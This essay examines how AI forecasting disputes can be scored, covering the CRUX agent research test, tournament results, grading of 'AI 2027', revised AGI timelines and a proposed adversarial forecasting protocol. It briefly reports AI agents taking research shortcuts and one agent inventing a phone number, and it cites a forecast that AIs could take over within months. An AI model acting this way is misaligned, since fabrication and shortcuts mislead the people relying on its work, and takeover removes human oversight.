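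The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later criticised. In fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again with a better design. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in similar ways.

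Before the experiments, twelve of the paper's coauthors predicted what would happen. They knew how the agent would work but not which questions it would get.

| Prediction | Coauthors' forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewers will give at least a "weak accept" | Median of 30% | No |
| The agent will produce some findings that interest the original authors | Median of 60% | Yes, minor ones |
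| It will take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not | 10 of 12 expected this | Yes |
| It will get stuck in errors it can't resolve | 9 of 11 expected this | No |
| Its paper will have obvious formatting faults | 7 of 11 expected this | Yes |

The coauthors were right to expect poor judgement but underestimated the agents' engineering. Their two median forecasts have good Brier scores (0.09 and 0.16), but two questions about one pair of tests are far too few to show forecasting skill. Individual forecasts varied a lot, and the coauthors had little confidence in them.

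Two papers are also a small sample of AI research, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred their own approach to the problem. Still, both agents exceeded NeurIPS's page limit, so the conference would have rejected the papers without review. Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews, the survey responses and as many of the agents' records as they could without revealing an unpublished paper.

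### Whose expectations did CRUX test?

CRUX is not an adversarial collaboration between the two sides of the AI debate. Kapoor and Narayanan belong to its core team, and Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report on the Georgetown workshop, is a collaborator. Neither CRUX paper shares an author with "AI 2027". Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt took part in conversations that informed the project, and Nicholas Carlini commented on the design of the app test. Kapoor and colleagues say the team has a range of expectations about AI, but an adversarial collaboration would also need an opponent who helps to choose the test and signs the result.

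Narayanan and Kapoor helped to lead the research test, which suits their view. They reduced the risk of bias by having researchers who wrote the original papers grade the agents' work and by trying a second model, but the graders were also coauthors of the CRUX paper. An opponent could have asked for independent graders and argued beforehand about which questions to use, how much help to give the agent and what score would count as success. In the Cogitate experiment, neutral researchers controlled the data, and supporters of both theories had approved the criteria.

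As of October 2026, the six signatories of the joint essay do not seem to have published a shared set of measurements for telling their two futures apart, and the CRUX launch paper does not contain one. The AI Futures Project made no recorded forecast for the research test, so nobody can calculate a Bayes factor between the two sides.

The result might not have distinguished between the two views anyway. An agent that does the engineering well but chooses research directions badly in mid-2026 fits the scenario in "AI 2027", where AI overtakes human researchers only during 2027. It also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that some bottlenecks will last for decades.

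Later rounds could be more informative, since anyone can repeat the test with new unpublished papers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to use more papers and newer models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5. If agents still could not produce an acceptable paper at the end of 2027, the timetable in "AI 2027" would look wrong. That would be weaker evidence against its authors' November 2025 forecasts, whose median dates for strong AGI were 2030 or later. If agents began to write good papers regularly, Narayanan and Kapoor would have one fewer possible bottleneck to cite, but they could still cite the ones outside the laboratory.

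## Which forecasts have held up so far?

A few good forecasts are weak evidence that someone understands AI. Suppose two forecasters answer a series of independent questions. The first gives every event a 60% chance, the second gives every event 40%, and the true chance is 60%. Each event that happens favours the first forecaster by a Bayes factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each one that doesn't happen favours the second by the same factor. On average, a question adds 0.6 × ln 1.5 − 0.4 × ln 1.5 = 0.081 to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the first forecaster. Starting from even odds, reaching 20 to 1 would therefore take about 37 questions, since ln 20 is about 3.0 and 3.0/0.081 is about 37.

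The better forecaster needs about 37 questions to expect odds of 20 to 1 in their favour. Even then, there is about an 11% chance that fewer than half of the 37 events happen, which would put the worse forecaster ahead. Bigger disagreements need fewer questions. If the two forecasters say 80% and 30% and the first is right, six questions are enough.

Disputes about AI rarely provide 37 independent questions, because so many of the answers depend on how fast AI improves. If the typical correlation between two answers is r, survey statisticians estimate that n answers are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. If r is 0.1, 37 questions are worth about 8 independent ones, and if r is 0.3, about 3. Adding similar questions hardly helps, because the formula's result can never exceed 1/r. The formula is only a rough guide for forecasts.

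### The 2022 tournament, three years later

The largest set of AI forecasts to have met its results so far comes from the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by mid-2025. (The tournament had 59 main questions, and FRI presumably gets 172 by counting each date or outcome separately.)

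Both groups underestimated AI progress. Language models did much better than they expected on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The Olympiad gold medal that won Yudkowsky his bet surprised them even more. These are the probabilities each group had given to the actual results.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Bayes factor for the experts |
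|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The four results are not independent, because all of them depended on how quickly language models improved. Multiplying the factors as if they were independent would give about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but treating the results as a single question gives a factor nearer 3. The experts therefore have a real but modest lead on AI, although they also gave each result a less than 50% chance.

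On climate technology, by contrast, both superforecasters and experts expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

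In all six cases the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Specialists may tend to be optimistic about the technology they study, and AI happened to be the field where optimism was right. Or the AI experts may have understood their field better than the superforecasters did. Six results are too few to tell which explanation is correct.

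Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat two very simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still no more accurate than extending the trend.

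According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. This makes the score hard to use in a dispute about AI risk, because someone who always predicts "no change" will have an excellent record until any sudden change of the kind that worries the concerned side.

FRI compared participants' accuracy on near-term questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, hoping to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so neither sceptics about AI risk nor people worried about it can claim that the better forecasters agree with them. But with only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on each person's accuracy score, which could hide a moderate correlation.

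The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The Bayes factor will be 9 in the experts' favour if he does and about 1.1 in the superforecasters' favour if he doesn't.

### A panel that answers every month

A one-off tournament can't show how forecasters respond to news. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. They answer new questions roughly every month, so the panel should build a long record much faster than the tournament did.

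The panel's best-known forecast is about AGI, which FRI defines as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, close to the 2047 given by a comparison group of superforecasters.

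Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, but a panel will already look too cautious if AI soon reaches levels the panel expected years later. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), FRI concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. FRI bases this on a trend rather than on resolved questions. An expert could also badly underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be right that AI will take decades to outperform professionals in every office job.

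Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that the website AI Digest ran that year, and the AI Futures Project, which helped with the analysis, cites two of the results. Respondents expected AI to reach 88% by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but it reached 81%. They also expected the leading AI companies' revenue to be about half of what it turned out to be. Someone who distrusts benchmarks would have expected respondents to underestimate the test score and overestimate revenue.

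### How fast is reality moving through "AI 2027"?

Most scenarios are too vague to grade, but "AI 2027" gave numbers with dates. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, checked them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimates that by the end of 2025, progress on the measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

To get this figure, the team gives each prediction a multiplier, which is 1 if reality is keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 if it is moving half as fast. An event that the scenario placed six months after publication but that took nine months would get a multiplier of about 0.67. The team then averages the predictions within each category, such as computing power or revenue, and combines the categories. Its aggregates range from 58% to 66%. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them were about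 computing power, and the team didn't want one subject to dominate the grade.

OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion the scenario predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The scenario's worst benchmark forecast was for SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that AI would improve from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

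One grade depends on which version of the forecast is used. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, at which an AI's success rate falls to a given level. At an 80% success rate, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the team's April 2025 model that matched the scenario's timing, but 0.66 times as fast as the curve the team published. The two figures differ because the published graph contained an error. Readers in April 2025 could see only the published curve, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for the forecast, while 1.04 is more informative about the model behind it.

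The low grade for "uplift" (how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research) has a similar complication. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that it was low mostly because the team had revised its estimate of the starting level. Suppose the team first thought AI was making this work 1.3 times as fast in early 2025, but now thinks the figure was 1.1. If the figure then rises to 1.3, AI has made progress, but the grade would show none because it is measured from the original estimate.

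The team itself judged that most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 also held up. AI agents impressed people in demonstrations but failed in practice, and companies used them anyway. The top American companies were closer together in the AI race than predicted, at no more than about two months apart instead of three to nine. One reader asked how the team could grade that prediction without saying which company was in the lead. He also complained that "frequently updated" could mean every day or every few months.

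The team published its calculations in a spreadsheet and reported an unflattering headline figure, so there is little sign that it graded itself generously. It did the exercise to produce a new forecast. In the scenario, the takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence runs through 2027. January 2027 is 21 months after the scenario's publication, and at 65% of the pace those 21 months become 32, which moves the start of the takeoff to the end of 2027. The same calculation moves the end to the middle of 2029. The team also expected growth in computing power to slow, so it pushed the whole period back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

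In August 2026 the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise, put the pace at 70–90% and used 75% for planning. Part of the rise may come from the choice of questions, since the team dropped its old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, including the SWE-bench forecast that had missed. The team also recorded some new errors. The scenario has China concentrating its AI projects under state control in mid-2026, but the team saw no sign of this. The team also thought that OpenAI and Anthropic were less secure than the company in the scenario.

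### Dates that moved out and then in

The team's dates have moved more than the grades. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the years by which Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. By AGI they mean AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved both dates about 18 months earlier, as reflected in the last row.

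| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The two men's forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021 and three years apart by April 2025. Almost all of the change came from Lifland. In 2022 he brought his date forward by ten years after AI beat his forecasts on MATH and MMLU, two of the benchmarks where results had surprised the tournament's participants. He attributes a later change at least partly to spending a lot of time with people who expected AGI soon. He may have been persuaded by better arguments or swayed by social pressure, and he can't easily tell which.

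Several newspapers reported in early 2026 that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast of doom. They compared 2027, the year the team had considered most likely, with a date from the team's new model. The model's website at the time showed results based on Lifland's assumptions, not Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's own median had still moved substantially in nine months, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

The team moved its dates closer again in April 2026, citing faster growth in METR's time horizon and the rapid spread of coding agents. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of what an AI would need to be able to do to replace a company's programmers. He had assumed it would need an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. An observer who trusts the time-horizon data but not Kokotajlo's impression should move their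 own dates by less than he did.

By August the team had added two other ways of estimating when AI could replace a company's programmers. One extrapolates revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. For the simplest version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo thought that AI was making programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that replacing the programmers would require an uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the date would be late 2027.

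All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different forecasters had chosen the main parameters for each method. The same people chose them for all three, and the AI Futures Project accepts that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. The uplift estimates also draw on surveys of AI company employees, who may misjudge their own speed as badly as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did.

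Since August, the team's forecasts have assumed that AI will progress as fast as is technically possible. This makes the forecasts clearer, but also harder to refute. If governments or companies slow AI down, the forecasts don't count, and people will disagree about how much of a slowdown is enough to rule them out.

### The November 2026 reversal

In November the team moved its forecasts much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows progress much. This is an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

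The "AI 2027" team's first grading put uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, well behind schedule. A METR investigation inside Anthropic later estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. If the estimate is correct, uplift is now five months ahead of schedule. That a single estimate could change the result this much suggests that neither grade is very firm.

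Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.) Part of the evidence came from models that Anthropic had not released, so anyone looking only at public models could reasonably have missed the change. Outsiders still can't check the whole argument, because Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published version, which also lacks some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

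In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than either "AI 2027" or METR's trend would imply. He thinks real work is messier than benchmark tasks and that the gap is widening.

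These findings can both be true. METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models improve, while Naam looked at the length of real tasks that AI can finish at other companies. Anthropic has not released comparable data on real tasks, so he could not run the same check there. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, they should soon complete much longer real tasks, and Naam's explanation will look better if they don't.

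Other forecasters moved in the same direction as the AI Futures Project, but not all moved as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who in 2021 expected a smooth acceleration over years, now thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. The forecasters were reacting to a single estimate with a wide range. None of these forecasts has been confirmed yet, though most will be testable by the end of 2027.

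### When a company grades its own goal

OpenAI went further than the AI Futures Project by setting a target, working towards it and judging whether it had succeeded. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set research priorities. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

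Whether OpenAI has met its goal of building an AI intern depends on how much human direction the intern is allowed. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Human interns also need help, so this doesn't refute the claim that OpenAI met its goal. But an outsider with the same data could have set a limit on interventions and concluded that OpenAI had missed it.

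OpenAI chose the definition and holds the records, and a success helps it attract investors and researchers. The AI Futures Project also has a stake in its scenario, but it graded that scenario against public data such as revenue and benchmark scores, and anyone who disagrees with its average can calculate their own. OpenAI's announcement is good evidence that its systems do a lot of useful research work, but much weaker evidence that anyone's forecast has come true, because nobody independent applied the criteria.

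### The joint essay after a year

None of the predictions in the November 2025 joint essay has reached its date yet, since the earliest date in it is 2027. For now, it is only possible to check whether events are moving in the predicted direction, and they are for some predictions but not others.

The prediction about benchmarks is going well. The six signatories thought that AI might match the best humans even on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles released in March 2026. People can solve all of them, and the best AI score at the time was about 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that included features designed by OpenAI. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) doesn't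 specify which setup counts and only rules out tuning the model separately for each task.

Faulty tests are another problem. The technology site The Decoder reported in 2026 that OpenAI had audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. The six had proposed comparing AI with expert humans under the same rules. That would be fair because a faulty test penalises both, but someone would have to pay the experts to take the test.

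The six made no forecast about everyday reliability that can be scored as right or wrong. They said only that they wouldn't be that surprised if AI still failed at tasks such as booking flights at the end of 2029, because an AI can do well on average and still behave far worse than any person would in the worst case. A test would therefore need hundreds of bookings and a limit on serious failures. The evidence from 2026 is consistent with their view. For example, the agent that published an iPhone app for the CRUX researchers did nearly everything correctly but made up a phone number.

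Their firmest prediction, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, has held up less well. In October 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts of new mathematics. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, although OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. If most of the results hold up, a reader who counts mathematics as science could fairly say that the prediction has already failed. A defender could answer that mathematics isn't an experimental science, or that people chose the problems, and the essay doesn't settle either point.

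The evidence is weaker in the laboratory sciences. Anthropic announced in September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a *New York Times* article, reports that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. That isn't independent discovery in any ordinary sense. Reviewers also rejected the two papers that agents wrote for the CRUX research test, which fits the original prediction too.

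The six also jointly predicted in Asterisk that, until strong AGI arrives, automating parts of AI research would make the whole process faster, "but not dramatically so", because other parts would hold it back. A speed-up of 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's estimated range, would fit that prediction, but 3 times would not. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's own safety policy. The six never defined "dramatically", so they could still claim to be right if the speed of research doubled.

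The last shared prediction was that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo and Lifland may no longer believe it. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and in early 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimate for the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence was about one year. But under Narayanan and Kapoor's theory, better research inside a laboratory can't produce strong AGI quickly.

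If Narayanan and Kapoor still hold that view, the two sides now have the strong near-term disagreement they failed to find at Georgetown. Suppose the AI Futures Project means 60% by "likely", and a sceptic gives a superhuman AI researcher a 5% chance of arriving in 2027. If it arrives that year, the Bayes factor will be 12 in the AI Futures Project's favour. If it doesn't, and nobody has deliberately slowed progress, the factor will be about 2.4 in the sceptic's favour.

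## How could two organisations set up a debate that can be scored later?

The Bayes factors for 2027 are hypothetical because the two sides do not seem to have published probabilities for the same question. Organisations that want a proper record can take most of the procedure from existing protocols and fill the gaps with lessons from the failures of earlier debates. Suppose two invented research groups, Alder and Birch, want to try this. Alder expects AI to take over AI research within a few years, while Birch expects human judgement to remain a bottleneck for much longer.

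### Before anyone makes a forecast

Alder and Birch should each start by describing the other's position and revising the description until the other accepts it, as Clark and Tetlock's Adversarial Collaboration Project recommends. The opponent needs to check the description because even careful people can leave out the main argument, as the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics did when they described the concerned group's position.

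Next they need an arbiter whom both sides trust, as Clark advises in slides published by the American Society for Nutrition (2022). The scholars surveyed by Isch and colleagues also recommended a written agreement that serves "almost as a contract". It should commit both sides to publishing whatever happens, since in one project they found, the two sides gave up on a joint paper and published separately. Some arbiters moved the two sides into separate email threads to negotiate, and one analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which.

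The scholars' most common advice was to choose opponents who are curious and willing to learn. An organisation can't choose its rival's character, but it can send people with these qualities. If a theory's main supporters refuse to take part, Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting those supporters' collaborators. They also recommend involving junior researchers, who are often less committed to a theory. Alder's director might later disown a junior employee's forecast, so the director should sign the agreement too.

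The two groups then look for questions. Clark, Isch and colleagues propose in *Assume a can opener* that rival teams identify the areas where each expects its own theory to explain more. Alder and Birch could each suggest ten questions on which they expect to do better, and everyone could privately give a quick probability for all twenty. They would keep the questions on which the probabilities differed widely and whose answers would change someone's mind. Starting with probabilities could also reveal differences like those the Georgetown workshop probably missed.

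### Collecting the forecasts

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a method for getting forecasts from a small group. Anderson-Samways and Delaney used it in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They asked whether the US government would lead the project that builds the first AI able to make AI research ten times as fast, assuming that someone in the United States builds one by 2035. They listed 82 candidates and invited 26. Eleven took part, six of them professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy.

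The online workshop lasted three hours. After some training, participants entered their probabilities and reasons without seeing anyone else's. The organisers then revealed all the answers under pseudonyms and showed the group data on 35 past American innovations. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects but 23% of the AI developments. Participants could revise their forecasts, discuss them with a facilitator from the research organisation RAND, and revise them again. The final forecasts averaged 34%, with the forecasters at 28% and the experts at 40%.

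The discussion changed the forecasts little, with the first ones accounting for about 90% of the variation in the final ones. IDEA lets forecasters keep disagreeing because it does not require consensus, unlike the older Delphi method as Anderson-Samways and Delaney describe it. Alder and Birch want a record of their disagreement, so they should combine forecasts within each organisation but not between them.

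The workshop also shows how easily people misread a question. Several participants didn't notice at first that a question about military control assumed a government-led project, which made their early answers invalid. To check answers to another question, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked for the overall probability of a government-led project and for the probabilities of five ways it could happen, which should add up to the same number. The two totals matched for seven participants, differed by one percentage point for three, and differed by eight points for one. Alder and Birch could try their questions on a few outsiders and build in similar checks.

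Both sides should also answer the same questions on the same day. The Mack Institute's *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* describes the criticism that forecasters in tournaments run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, could choose which questions to answer and when. Someone who answers a week before the deadline usually knows more than someone who answered a year earlier, so comparing their scores can be misleading.

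### Who speaks for an organisation?

An organisation's staff may disagree with each other as much as with the opponent. If Alder reports 70%, all ten of its forecasters may have said 70%, or five may have said 95% and five 45%. Suppose the event doesn't happen. If all ten said 70%, they each get a Brier score of 0.49. If they were split, those who said 95% get 0.90 and those who said 45% get 0.20. Knowing about this difference would be useful to Alder before its next forecast.

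If the two groups recorded only the spread of their employees' forecasts, Alder could later point to whichever employee was right. They should therefore list their forecasters in advance, use the median as the official number, and publish the individual forecasts under pseudonyms. A fixed rule also makes it harder for managers to negotiate a number that suits their funders or customers. The AI Futures Project did something similar when it published three people's median dates for strong AGI instead of one date for the team.

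Lucia Melloni, a neuroscientist who helped to run the Cogitate experiment, asks in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How adversarial collaboration makes better science better scientists* who is supposed to change their minds after a result. When the debate is between organisations, the agreement can name those people. Alder's listed forecasters would promise to answer again after the result, even if they had left Alder, and its director would promise to publish their new median answer.

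Confidential evidence is harder to handle. If Alder has seen an AI company's unreleased models, it could make one forecast from public evidence and another from everything it knows. Outsiders could compare the two to see how much the secret evidence affects Alder's forecast. The arbiter could inspect that evidence under a confidentiality agreement. If even publishing the second forecast would reveal too much, the arbiter could keep it sealed until the question resolves.

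A company with money at stake can also influence the outcome, for example by releasing a model a week before the deadline. Alder and Birch should avoid questions whose outcome either of them, or a company that funds them, can decide. They should also avoid grading themselves, as OpenAI did with its research intern.

### Who pays, and who judges?

The organisation that pays for the debate should not choose the participants. The funder of FRI's 2023 project partly chose them. Funding can raise doubts even when nobody interferes. The Templeton World Charity Foundation gave the Adversarial Collaboration Project a grant to popularise its method, and also helped pay for Isch and colleagues' survey of whether the method is worthwhile. The survey may still be right, but independently funded evidence would be more persuasive.

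Alder and Birch could each put half the money into an account that the arbiter controls, before anyone makes a forecast. Neither could then stop an unwelcome test by refusing to pay. If one group is much poorer, an outside funder could pay for everything, as long as it had no say in the questions or in who takes part. Each side would name its own forecasters, and the arbiter would recruit any graders needed.

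The judge also needs a written procedure for settling disputes. Anderson-Samways and Delaney define their AI system by an ideal experiment in which research teams work with or without it. That experiment may never be run, so they name a panel of AI experts to decide instead. Yudkowsky and Christiano managed with a less formal procedure, but only because Christiano was willing to announce that he had lost.

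### A complete entry

Alder and Birch's first entry could look like this.

| Part | What the two sides write down |
|---|---|
| Larger dispute | Will at least one AI company do all its AI research without human researchers by the end of 2032? Alder says 60% and Birch says 10%. |
| Claim to test | In a test in late 2028, AI agents will write acceptable papers on at least 10 of 20 research questions. |
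| Alder's forecast | 70% (nine forecasters, from 40% to 90%). Agents already do the engineering well, and training on longer projects will teach them to choose better ideas. |
| Birch's forecast | 20% (seven forecasters, from 5% to 45%). Good research judgement takes years of feedback, which agents can't get in training. |
| Resolution criteria | The arbiter finds 40 papers that a leading AI conference has accepted but nobody has made public. Birch picks 20. For each, an agent gets the main question, 14 days and $10,000. Alder picks the model and software from anything on sale on 1 October 2028. Three reviewers read each agent's paper and each original without knowing which is which. A paper is acceptable if at least two of them recommend it. |
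| When the entry is void | Fewer than 14 of the 20 original papers pass, or the test does not take place. |
| Source | The reviewers' signed scores, which the arbiter publishes. |
| Judge | The arbiter. Either side can appeal to a panel of three. Each side names one member now, and those two choose the third. |
| Dates | Both sides submit forecasts on 1 March 2027. The arbiter announces the result by 31 December 2028. |
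| If the answer is yes | Alder goes up to 75% on the larger dispute. Birch goes up to 30% and starts a programme on fully automated research. |
| If the answer is no | Alder goes down to 25% and moves half its emergency-planning budget to other work. Birch goes down to 5%. |

The entry avoids several weaknesses of the CRUX research test, which used only two papers and had reviewers who knew that an AI had written them. Each side also controls something it might otherwise complain about. Alder chose the software, so it can't blame a failure on poor software, and Birch picked the questions, so it can't say they were too easy.

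Both sets of forecasts are consistent, since 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 25 = 60 and 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. The gap on the larger dispute is now 50 percentage points, and would shrink to 45 after a yes or 20 after a no. A yes would give Alder a Brier score of 0.09 and Birch 0.64, with a Bayes factor of 3.5 in Alder's favour. A no would give Alder 0.49 and Birch 0.04, with a factor of about 2.7 in Birch's favour.

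The last two rows allow a second check. A month after the result, both sides publish new forecasts on the larger dispute. If the answer is no and Alder lowers its forecast only to 55%, it may have a good explanation, but readers will see that it had promised to lower it to 25%.

### Are probabilities the right thing to record?

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a CSET brief, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability hides how much people don't know. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know that at least one of the six sides has a star, so your "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. The three hidden sides might all have stars, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility measures how much you don't know. If you assume that the hidden sides are like the visible ones, the probability is 1/3.

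For AI risk, Lohn proposes three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and the probability is C/(C + N). He shows that FRI's two groups could have had the same belief in 2023 even though their initial probabilities differed by a factor of 250.

| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
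|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.1% |
| Concerned group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 25% |

With these numbers, the groups would agree about the evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against one, so the sceptics should spend their time explaining why they expect humanity to be safe. Many other sets of numbers give the same probabilities, and Lohn thinks the groups' actual arguments suggest their beliefs did differ. FRI didn't ask the groups about this, so nobody can tell how large the difference was.

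The main reply is that a probability can be scored. If the die shows a star, the Brier score is 0.69 for a forecast of 1/6, 0.44 for 1/3 and 0.11 for 4/6. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.03, 0.11 and 0.44. Someone who recorded only belief and plausibility could afterwards pick whichever number looked better. Lohn accepts that analysts have had more practice with probabilities, and says he wants alternatives mainly to help people understand and communicate risk better, rather than to improve accuracy.

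Combining several people's beliefs creates further problems. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If they represent certainty that there will be no catastrophe, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. He acknowledges that the formulas can give strange and varied results.

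Lohn would still ask for probabilities, but would also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. Alder and Birch could easily add these questions and score only the probabilities. Their conditional forecasts already express some of their ignorance in a form that readers can check, since Alder's 25% and 75% show how far one result could change its forecast. Anderson-Samways and Delaney instead asked participants for a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer of a perfectly rational forecaster with all available information. The average range was 11% to 61%, but nobody can check it because no such forecaster exists.

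### Is forecasting research worth the money?

*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a post by a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, says that effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, have put nearly $100 million into forecasting without tangible results. It contrasts this with a malaria charity that it credits with saving about 200,000 lives. It also says that forecasting's supporters started with a tool they enjoyed using and then looked for a problem it could solve.

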